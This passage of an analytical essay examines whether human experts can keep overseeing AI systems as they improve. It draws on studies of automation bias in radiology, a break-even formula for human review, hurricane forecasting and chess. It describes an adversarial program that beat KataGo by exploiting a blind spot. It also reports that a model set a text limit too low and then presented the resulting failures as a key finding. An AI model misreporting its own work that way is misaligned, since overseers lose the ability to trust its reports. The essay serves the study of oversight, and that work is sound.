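*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people learning mathematics. Those who had ChatGPT's help improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who had no help. The circuit trial was a harder test, because its comparison group had feedback to learn from. The mathematics was also standard material, which a model can explain as thousands of textbooks do.

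Models may help pass on what human experts know but cannot explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o then wrote guidance based on what the experts had done. The researchers asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to new mistakes, 99 of them without guidance and the rest with one of several kinds.

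Without guidance, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. The gap was 0.43 points with guidance drawn from interviews with expert tutors, and it disappeared with GPT-4o's guidance. But GPT-4o's guidance outdid the interview guidance mainly by making replies more caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and people wrote them soon after reading the guidance. The method could still help a profession record its skills before its most experienced members retire, but the results don't show that people can learn from a model what no human expert knows.

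### Doing well with a tutor and learning from it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) shows how far performance with AI can diverge from learning. The experiment included nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, students practiced problems on material they had already covered in class, then took an exam without any help. During practice, some students used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that had been given instructions, written with input from teachers, to support learning. The rest had only their notes and textbook.

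| Help during practice | Practice score compared with notes and textbook only | Exam score compared with notes and textbook only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, only 51 percent of its answers were correct, so some students may have learned its mistakes. A more accurate model would make that less of a problem, but students who copied correct answers would still miss the practice. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students with the chatbot did not think they had learned any less.

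The guarded tutor is closer to what the safeguard would use. It more than doubled students' practice scores, yet they did no better on the exam than students with a textbook. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against treating the higher practice scores as a gain in learning. It also describes a more favorable result from Kestin and colleagues, whose AI tutor for university physics produced larger immediate gains than classes built around active participation. A well-designed tutor can evidently teach, but a radiologist who gets good results with a tutor's help has not necessarily learned anything.

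Few experiments test people again weeks later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that Barcaui did this with 120 students. On a surprise test after 45 days, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

*When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes an experiment in which Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani followed more than 200 chess-club members through 12 weeks of training with a chess engine. The program alerted all players when a position contained an important opportunity, let them look for the move, and then told them whether they had found it. Half the players also had a button that revealed the best move. By the end they were pressing it every three or four moves, though some said they knew it would hurt their learning. Players without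 the button improved by 64 percent and those with it by 30 percent, and a difference remained when the researchers tested them again weeks later.

The experiment had no group that trained without AI, and *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, notes that the players also had regular coaching, so the full 64 percent cannot be attributed to the program. But the experiment shows that people can learn much more from the same engine when it withholds the answer until they have tried.

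Learners may not choose the most useful feedback. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse. A radiologist who could choose which of her readings to review might likewise favor the ones she got right.

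### The practice objection

The main objection to the third premise is that people lose skill when they don't practice, and learning new concepts doesn't restore it. To read a scan, a radiologist has to search it systematically, notice a faint spot, and recognize the many harmless things that look suspicious. A newly extracted sign may help her interpret a spot, but only once she has noticed it. The airline pilots in Casner's simulator had navigated without a computer earlier in their careers but lacked recent practice, which a lecture on some new principle of navigation would not have given them.

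Most of the evidence that people can learn from machines does not answer this objection, because the learners kept practicing. The Go professionals and chess grandmasters still played every tournament game without help. Brinkmann's participants had no existing skill to lose. None of these groups resembles radiologists who leave most of their scans to a model and take an occasional course on what it has learned.

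Shin, Kim and Kim also examined Korean Go professionals who did their military service in 2015, before AlphaGo. They could enter at most about one tournament a month, yet the quality of their first 50 moves did not change significantly. Experts may therefore keep some skills through a year or two of reduced practice. But openings depend more on stored knowledge than other parts of the game do, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the players' match results may have suffered.

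Supporters of extraction can reply that it supplies practice as well as concepts. Each AlphaZero concept was a set of positions, and the grandmasters had to look for a move before they saw AlphaZero's. If researchers found a new sign of cancer inside a model, they would also have scans with and without it. A radiologist could read these without the model, commit to an answer and then see the confirmed diagnosis. She would practice searching and judging while she learned the sign. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites research showing that this kind of effort can improve long-term memory and help people apply what they know to new problems, even if they do worse at first.

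This is a good reply, but the benefit may come from practice rather than from extraction. A hospital already has thousands of old scans with known diagnoses. Its radiologists could read a few dozen each week without AI and check their answers, and nobody would need to look inside a model. If practice is what preserves their skill, this would probably work as well as the exercises from extraction, at a much lower cost. Extraction would then be worth paying for only where it teaches something new.

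Exercises built around one concept could even be worse practice, because a radiologist who knows that every scan in a set concerns the same sign does not have to work out what to look for, which is much of the difficulty in ordinary work. The grandmasters' puzzles were not labeled by concept. Exercises for radiologists should probably be unlabeled too, and should mix different concepts with routine cases.

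### Separating the concepts from the practice

An experiment could measure how much learning concepts from a model and ordinary practice each contribute to radiologists' skill. Researchers would recruit radiologists who use a model every day, test them without it, and then randomly assign them to three groups. The first would practice on scans chosen to teach concepts extracted from a model, with an explanation of each concept where one exists. The second would read the same number of ordinary scans for the same number of hours, with the same feedback on the diagnosis. The third would do no extra practice. Six months later, everyone would read new scans without AI. Some would be ordinary cases, and in others the right answer would depend on a sign that only the first group had studied.

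| Result after six months | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both practice groups do equally well on ordinary scans, and better than the third group | Practice preserves existing skill, and the concepts add nothing to it |
| The concept group does best on scans that depend on the new signs | People retain extracted knowledge and can use it unaided |
| The concept group does worse than the other practice group on ordinary scans | Teaching the concepts has displaced useful practice |

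More than one of these could happen at once. If extraction taught new signs and ordinary practice preserved everything else, hospitals would need both.

Suppose radiologists' scores on such a test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a 5-point difference between groups is large enough to matter. The experiment would need about 63 radiologists in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. That is far more than the four grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero, but a group of large hospitals could recruit that many.

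The radiologists would have to be tested after a delay, and they would have to keep using the model during that delay, because that is when their skills would fade. A test on the last day of the course would favor whatever they had just studied.

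## Whether experts who know the domain catch the model's errors

A radiologist who reads scans well on her own may still approve a wrong finding once a model has suggested it. The fourth premise, that competent experts catch the errors that matter, therefore depends partly on how experts respond to a model's answer. Researchers can test it by showing experts wrong answers and counting how many they reject.

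### What an overseer needs besides knowledge

*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists three things oversight can achieve, in order of difficulty. An overseer may take over when the system fails (handover), pick out its bad outputs (error detection), or work with it so that the two do better than either would alone (synergy). An overseer who rejects nearly everything will detect most errors, but synergy also requires a low false alarm rate.

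Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the overseer has a hit rate *h* and a false alarm rate *f*. Suppose also that she replaces every wrong output she rejects with the right one, and every correct output she rejects with a wrong one. The share of wrong results after her review is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she let through, and the second is the errors she added. Her review helps only if the total is less than *e*. The formula weights all errors equally, although a missed tumor is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital should therefore measure the hit rate separately for tumors the model misses and harmless spots it flags.

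Experts need more than domain knowledge to catch a model's errors reliably. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognize a risk, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and wants to do the job properly.

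Experts also need time to catch errors. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for points the AI had awarded unjustly or to focus on borderline cases. Others liked checking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may keep people motivated but is unlikely to lead them to the worst mistakes. The workshops were meant to help design better software for overseers, and the study does not report what share of the errors participants caught.

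Experts can have the authority to overrule a model and still seldom use it. If a hospital requires radiologists to write a justification when they reject the model's output but not when they approve it, busy radiologists will overrule the model less often.

Finally, the overseer needs her own judgment to compare with the model's. If she forms it only after seeing the model's answer, that answer may influence where she looks and what she thinks she sees.

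### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

In the best-known measurement of this influence, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists thought came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

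| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two in proportion to the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who simply accepted every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time, so only the most experienced group did better than that, and barely. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and spoiled about a fifth of the correct ones, as if they had been changing ratings at random. (They may have rejected more of the wrong suggestions than this, since a radiologist can reject one wrong category and choose another.)

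The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that the least experienced did, but even they gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases. With a more accurate system, the same rates would have led to worse results than accepting every suggestion.

The experiment does not show how often radiologists would correct a real product's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the radiologists believed they were getting AI advice but were not using a deployed tool. A real system's mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, because they tend to occur on scans that are difficult for everyone. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without any suggestion.

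### Later experiments

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers, three at each level of experience, examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. For the moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for the very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

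With three people in each group, one unusually independent reader could account for much of the difference. But the result is encouraging, because the senior readers appear to have ignored the false marks completely. They still made many errors of their own, finding something suspicious in 11 of 30 readings of harmless vessels, whether or not the AI had marked anything.

Catching a model's errors may not take decades of experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents early in their training with advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Misleading AI estimates nearly halved the early residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the advanced residents did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones. When the AI was wrong about a malignant case, the advanced residents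 chose the right next step for the patient 96 percent of the time. Even with correct AI estimates, the early residents gave only 44 percent of malignant cases the right BI-RADS category, so some of their errors reflected what they had not yet learned.

Experts find errors of omission harder to resist. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten mammography readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, examined the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The cases included real errors by the tool, which had missed 14 cancers and marked something suspicious in 14 healthy patients.

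Without the tool, the median reader caught 71 percent of the cancers that the tool had missed, but with it only 39 percent. The readers had found many of these cancers six weeks earlier, so they evidently knew enough to find them, and better teaching about cancer would not have addressed the main problem.

Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less when the tool had missed a cancer. They fixated on 0.44 points a second instead of 0.47, and held each fixation for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are small, but cancer detections fell by almost half. Perhaps the readers looked at many of the tumors but, without a mark from the tool, decided there was nothing to report.

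With the tool, the readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy patients it had marked, up from 21 percent when they read alone. The tool gives each mark a score from 0 to 100, and in one example from the study the three marks scored only 35, 35 and 10. Low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious. A false mark also gives a radiologist something specific to examine and dismiss, but when the model misses a tumor, she has to notice it herself on a scan that seems to have been checked already.

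This may be why senior readers resisted the AI's errors so well in the aneurysm study, where those errors were false alarms. The evidence suggests that seniority helps a great deal against errors of this kind. There is less reason to expect it to help as much when the model misses something, and misses are often the errors that matter most.

One remedy is for radiologists to record their own reading before they see the model's. In Chen's experiment, this might have preserved the 71 percent hit rate on cancers the model missed, if the readers had then kept to their first judgment. It would also have preserved more of their false alarms. Because radiologists would have to read every scan in full, a hospital that wanted the model to save reading time would lose most of the saving.

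### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Dratsch suggested several remedies to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Developers often go further and attach an explanation to each output, hoping that a bad explanation will expose a bad answer.

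Explaining an AI's recommendations often doesn't help people catch its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI recommendations with and without explanations, on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. With explanations, people accepted more recommendations, both correct and incorrect, so they caught fewer of the AI's errors.

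Doctors had a better chance to spot the fault in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). It asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some received predictions from models with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73 percent. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which for a biased model could be irrelevant to the disease. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

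Explanations can help people catch a model's errors when they make its answers much easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation let them check the route quickly. A heat map on a chest scan, by contrast, shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to do the difficult part, which is deciding whether the spot is cancer.

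Greater suspicion of AI does not necessarily mean better oversight, since someone who distrusts every suggestion will reject more of the good ones as well as more of the bad ones. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of explanations and of attempts to shape radiologists' attitudes toward AI, therefore compared each rating with both the truth and the AI's suggestion, to tell good judgment from general stubbornness. It also took account of each radiologist's past use of detection software. A senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with it.

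### Illusions of understanding

An expert who has studied what a model knows may also become too sure of her ability to check it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. They cite experiments in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People who search the internet for explanations and students who answer test questions with AI make a similar mistake.

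Scientists can be misled in a similar way when a model predicts well. Suppose a model predicts which lung spots are cancer with 97 percent accuracy, and a researcher concludes that the features it uses must be features of the cancer itself. The model may instead rely on something that accompanies cancer in its data, such as marks on the image from the scanner used for very sick patients. Messeri and Crockett note that even the most accurate model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data.

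Their paper bases its argument on psychology experiments and doesn't measure how often working scientists have these illusions. They think the risk may be low when people use AI for tasks within their own expertise, such as writing code they could have written themselves. This supports keeping experts competent. But a radiologist who has just learned a new sign from a model has little experience with it, so she is closer to a beginner in that part of her knowledge.

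The illusion is dangerous for oversight because it removes her reason to order another scan or call a colleague. If she wrongly believes she understands a finding, she will approve it, and the hospital's records will show that an expert checked it.

### The Go program that lost to an amateur

People have also found serious faults in systems stronger than themselves. KataGo, which Shin and colleagues used to grade professional Go players, is far stronger than any of them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though not by playing Go well.

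It led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. In Go, a player who completely surrounds a group of stones captures it. KataGo kept estimating that it would almost certainly win until shortly before it lost the whole ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the program's games and learned to carry out the plan himself. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. He said a person would quite easily spot the danger to the ring.

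Pelrine knew Go well enough to understand and exploit the fault without examining KataGo's internals, but a program had found the fault first. Professionals had studied with KataGo for years without noticing it, because such rings rarely form in ordinary games. A researcher who graded players by KataGo's estimates would also have marked the attacker's winning moves as mistakes. The same problem arises when grandmasters are graded by their agreement with AlphaZero.

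Experts may recognize a model's blunder as soon as they are shown it but still have little chance of finding it by watching the model work. A radiologist who reviews ordinary scans mostly sees cases the model handles well. To find the cases it handles badly, a hospital would need someone to search for them deliberately, perhaps with a program built to do so.

### Epoch AI grades the models by hand

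The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do regularly. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, analyzing data centers and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt per task without human help. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other.

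Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In a pilot study of other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Catching this fault required some knowledge of such experiments, since a reader without it could have accepted the finding as an interesting result. Someone who had run them would know to check whether the models had failed at the task or had reached the text limit.

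Hong (2026) published the next round in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Epoch's staff could therefore still find shortcomings in the models that did best on automated tests.

The staff had most of what an overseer needs. They still did this kind of work themselves, had written down what they expected, and could reject anything that fell short. This made the grading slower than a standard benchmark, and it is very different from reading scans all afternoon with a model's answer already on the screen. Nobody had an independent list of every mistake, so Epoch's scores reflect only the faults the graders noticed and cannot show what share of the mistakes they caught.

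Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If Epoch had used the same models as graders, they would probably have missed some of these faults. A judge with the same standards as the author is likely to make the same mistakes, and this includes people who learned their standards from the model.

### Experts who inherit the model's mistakes

A radiologist who learns a sign of cancer from a model also learns the model's mistakes about it. If the sign is wrong for some patients, the model will misread their scans, and she will agree with the misreading because she sees the sign she was taught.

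Suppose she catches 70 percent of the model's errors that have nothing to do with what she learned from it, and none of the errors that the teaching contained. If half of all errors are of the second kind, her overall hit rate is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 0% = 35%

The teaching may still have been worthwhile, because it should also make her less likely to reject correct findings. Suppose the model is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and that before the teaching she caught 70 percent of its errors and wrongly rejected 4 percent of its correct findings. By the formula above, 5.3 results in 100 would be wrong after her review, slightly more than with the model alone. If the teaching halves the share of errors she catches to 35 percent but cuts the share of correct findings she rejects to 1 percent, only 4.2 in 100 will be wrong.

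On these figures, she made the results slightly worse before the teaching and makes them modestly better after it. But the teaching achieves this by making her agree with the model more often, including when it is wrong. If the mistakes she adopts from the model are mostly missed tumors, patients could be worse off even though total errors have fallen.

A second opinion is much less useful when both radiologists learned from the same model. If two radiologists each independently catch 70 percent of errors, together they catch 91 percent, because both miss only 30 percent of 30 percent, or 9 percent. But if half the errors come from a mistake that both were taught, they catch none of that half and 91 percent of the other, or about 46 percent in all. A third radiologist who was taught the same mistake could not raise the total above 50 percent.

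Messeri and Crockett compare this kind of uniformity to planting a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole field open to the same disease. They worry that scientists who all adopt the same AI tools will come to ask only the questions those tools can answer. A medical profession that learned its new signs from one widely used model would have a similar weakness. Doctors would agree with each other and might take that as evidence that they were right.

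Withholding the teaching would not solve the problem. A radiologist who has never heard of a new sign may reject every finding based on it, which would catch all the wrong findings but also discard all the correct ones. After the lesson, she may accept every such finding, which would keep the correct ones but miss all the errors. In either case, she can't tell which findings are correct. She needs to know when the sign is misleading, and she is unlikely to learn this from a model that gets those cases wrong.

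### Testing a concept before teaching it

One reply is that researchers can test an extracted concept on patients before teaching it to radiologists. For example, a mark left by one hospital's scanner should stop predicting cancer at a hospital that assigns patients to scanners differently. Radiologists would then not be taught to treat the mark as a sign of cancer, so they would have a better chance of noticing when the model relied on it.

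This is a strong reply, and testing could restore much of the radiologist's ability to catch the model's errors, which she loses by inheriting some of them. Suppose testing keeps half of the mistaken lessons out of the course. The model will still make the corresponding errors, but the radiologist can now catch them at her usual rate. The share of the model's errors that she has inherited falls from 50 to 25 percent, and her hit rate rises from 35 to 52.5 percent.

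Testing can also provide knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose researchers find 200 patients with the sign, and 180 turn out to have cancer. The 20 exceptions may have something in common, such as an old infection. Radiologists who learn the exceptions along with the sign can reject some findings they would otherwise have approved.

But a test of ordinary size can miss rare exceptions. If the sign misleads in one patient in 200, a sample of 200 has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no such patient. Researchers would need about 600 patients to be 95 percent sure of including even one, and a single exception would look like bad luck. A common, harmless-looking mistake is therefore easier to remove than a rare one, even if the rare one is fatal.

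The diagnoses in the test also have to be independent of the model. Once a hospital relies on the model, patients it has cleared may not get a biopsy, so a tumor it missed can go into the records as a healthy lung. A concept tested against those records would seem more reliable than it is. Researchers can avoid this by following patients long enough for a missed tumor to become apparent. Chen's study, for example, confirmed normal mammograms with three years of follow-up. That is good evidence, but few developers will wait that long before replacing a model.

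Developers could also use the test results to correct the model. This would help patients, but it would remove some of the errors that the radiologist had just learned to catch. To catch the remaining errors, which the test had not revealed, she would have to rely on what she had learned from pathology reports, her own patients, and scans she had read before seeing the model's output.

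## How oversight weakens as models outpace what can be extracted

Developers correct the errors they find, so each new version of a model tends to leave fewer for a radiologist to catch. She can fall behind even if her own skill stays the same, because the model has improved. She can also fall behind because the model has learned things about lungs that no method can extract and teach her. Either problem would undermine the fifth premise, that extraction can keep up with the model.

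### When review adds more errors than it removes

An overseer's review helps if the error rate it leaves, *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, is lower than the model's error rate *e*. With *h* as her hit rate and *f* as her false alarm rate, this simplifies to

(1 − *e*)*f* < *eh*

The left side is the errors she adds and the right side is the errors she removes, so more than half of her rejections have to be right. Solving for *e* gives the break-even point:

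*e* > *f* / (*h* + *f*)

Suppose a radiologist catches 70 percent of a model's errors and rejects 2 percent of its correct findings, which is far better than any group did in Dratsch's mammography experiment. Her review breaks even when the model's error rate is 0.02/0.72, or about 2.8 percent.

| Model's error rate | Error rate after her review | Share of her rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|
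| 10% | 4.8% | 80% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 65% |
| 2.8% | 2.8% | 50% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 3% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but she removes about half of the errors when the model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and more than doubles them when it is wrong in 1 percent.

Catching more errors would not solve this. Even if she caught every error, she would still reject 2 percent of the correct findings, so she would break even when the model was wrong about 2 percent of the time. At her current catch rate, to improve on a model that is wrong once in 100 cases, she would have to reject fewer than 0.7 percent of its correct findings. For a model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, she would have to reject fewer than about one in 1,400. Her false alarm rate has to fall roughly as fast as the model's error rate.

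Her hit rate probably won't stay at 70 percent either. Developers tend to fix common, recognizable errors first, so those that remain are likely to be harder to notice. If her hit rate fell to 30 percent, her break-even point would rise to about 6 percent.

Extraction could help by reducing false alarms. If learning the model's new signs cut the reviewer's false alarm rate from 2 to 0.5 percent, her review would be useful until the model's error rate fell to 0.7 percent. But researchers and teachers would have to achieve a similar reduction for each new generation of models.

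### Second looks and costly errors

A hospital could use the radiologist's rejections to decide which patients get a second look, such as another scan or a colleague's opinion, instead of letting her answer replace the model's. If the second look were always right, her review could never add errors. With a model that is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the hospital would take a second look at 2.7 findings in every 100 and reduce the error rate to 0.3 percent, which is nearly four second looks for each error caught. If the model were wrong in only 0.1 percent of cases, catching each error would take about 30 second looks.

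Real second looks are sometimes wrong too, so they help only if they are wrong less often than the model is on the findings she has flagged. When the model's overall error rate is 1 percent, it is wrong on 26 percent of the flagged findings, so a second look that is wrong on 10 percent of them helps. When the overall rate is 0.1 percent, the model is wrong on only 3 percent of the flagged findings, and the same second look would do more harm than good. Second looks therefore lower the break-even error rate, but a good enough model will still fall below it.

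Some errors also matter much more than others. If letting a wrong finding through is 20 times as bad as overturning a correct one, the break-even point becomes *f* / (20*h* + *f*), or about 0.14 percent for the radiologist in the table. Where a single failure could kill thousands, an overseer could reasonably raise many false alarms for each one she prevents.

This only works if she can catch the catastrophic failures, and her overall hit rate may be a poor guide to that. If such a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, someone who checks 100 outputs a day will see one about every 100 working days. Even a million outputs would contain only about 100 of these failures, which is hardly enough to estimate precisely how often she catches them.

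### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model

Hurricane forecasting is a good way to compare experts with models, because forecasts can be checked against the storm within days. Every six hours, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast of a storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. They consult many models and decide which to trust and how to combine them. In 2025 they began using AI models, including one from DeepMind. As the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains, conventional models solve the equations of the atmosphere, while AI models predict from patterns learned from decades of past weather.

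Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would normally take meteorology about a decade. Forecasters thus had to adjust to it within a year or two.

The center checks its forecasts after each season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these average errors in storm position for 2025, in nautical miles:

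| Days ahead | Atlantic, official forecast | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official forecast | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Each comparison uses the same occasions for the specialists and DeepMind's model, and includes only model forecasts that reached the specialists in time. In eight of the ten comparisons, the specialists would have been more accurate on average if they had copied DeepMind's track. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms, so the small Atlantic difference at that range means little.

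DeepMind's model was again more accurate than the official track forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days, even after forecasters had a season's experience with it. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) presents these figures, which come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and run to September 6, 2026.

Some of this gap may be deliberate. Officials order evacuations based on these forecasts, so specialists prefer to adjust them gradually and wait to see whether a change in the models lasts. According to Local 10, the center knows that it gives up some accuracy this way. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and more steadily. Steadier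 forecasts benefit the public, though a program could presumably smooth the model's forecasts too.

Specialists have done better at predicting wind speed. In 2025 their forecasts were more accurate than DeepMind's at every range in the eastern Pacific and about equal in the Atlantic. From 2023 to 2025 specialists also outperformed the models in the comparison at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. They detected a larger share of these events and scored higher on the measure Cangialosi and colleagues used, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Rapid intensification is rare and dangerous, so an expert's judgment about it is valuable even if she adds nothing on an ordinary day. But the center used no AI models for most of that period, so the result mainly shows an advantage over older models.

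The specialists also have information the model lacks. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. This is a stronger reason to keep specialists than superior judgment would be, at least until developers give the model the same data.

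In 2025, the official forecast did not surpass DeepMind's model on track error, although Wallace Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, told the National Weather Service that it surpasses any individual model. Hogsett also said that researchers were still working on ways to help forecasters understand why an AI model gives a particular answer. Without such an explanation, a forecaster can compare the model's track with other models' tracks, but this can mislead. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. A forecaster who distrusted the AI track because the other models disagreed would have rejected a correct forecast.

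Official forecasts have meanwhile become more accurate. In the Atlantic in 2025, average track errors were 5 to 14 percent below those of the previous five years. In the eastern Pacific, the center set accuracy records for forecasts one to five days ahead, though the storms there were somewhat easier to predict than usual. Experts with a good model can be more accurate than they have ever been and still be less accurate than the model alone.

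### Correspondence chess

Chess players have worked with machines stronger than themselves for much longer. In correspondence chess, a game can last more than a year and the rules allow engines, so each side is effectively a person working with several programs. Most players can afford powerful engines and large databases of games. Winning used to require a person to contribute something that the opponent's engines did not provide.

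*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how this worked in a game Jon Edwards played before he won the 32nd world championship. The engines of the time and a book on the opening both recommended castling, which kept White a pawn ahead. But the resulting endgame was a draw, because the two sides' bishops moved on squares of different colors and Black could block the dark ones. Edwards moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame, and won. The engines could not calculate far enough ahead to detect the difference, but a player who knew how such endgames usually turn out did not need to.

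Wins like this have become much rarer. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won his with only two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Edwards attributes the change to neural-network engines. In another game from the same final, he spent dozens of moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn. The next step of his plan would have taken more than the 50 moves the rules allow without a capture or a pawn move, so he tried something else, and the game ended in a draw.

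The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, players had finished 54 percent of its games. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that all were draws. Some of the remaining games may still produce a winner, since players can agree to a draw early but a win often takes a long time.

Two teams could draw every game even if their human members were correcting important mistakes, because chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly. A match between such teams and the same engines playing alone would be better evidence of whether the people contribute anything. But if human judgment still made a large difference, one would expect the best players to win occasionally, as Edwards used to.

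### Concepts that become clearer and then alien

Better teaching might help forecasters and chess players catch up, if researchers could extract what the models know. Olah's conjecture that concepts become alien is part of a broader account in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, where Hubinger describes interpretability as falling, rising and falling again as models improve.

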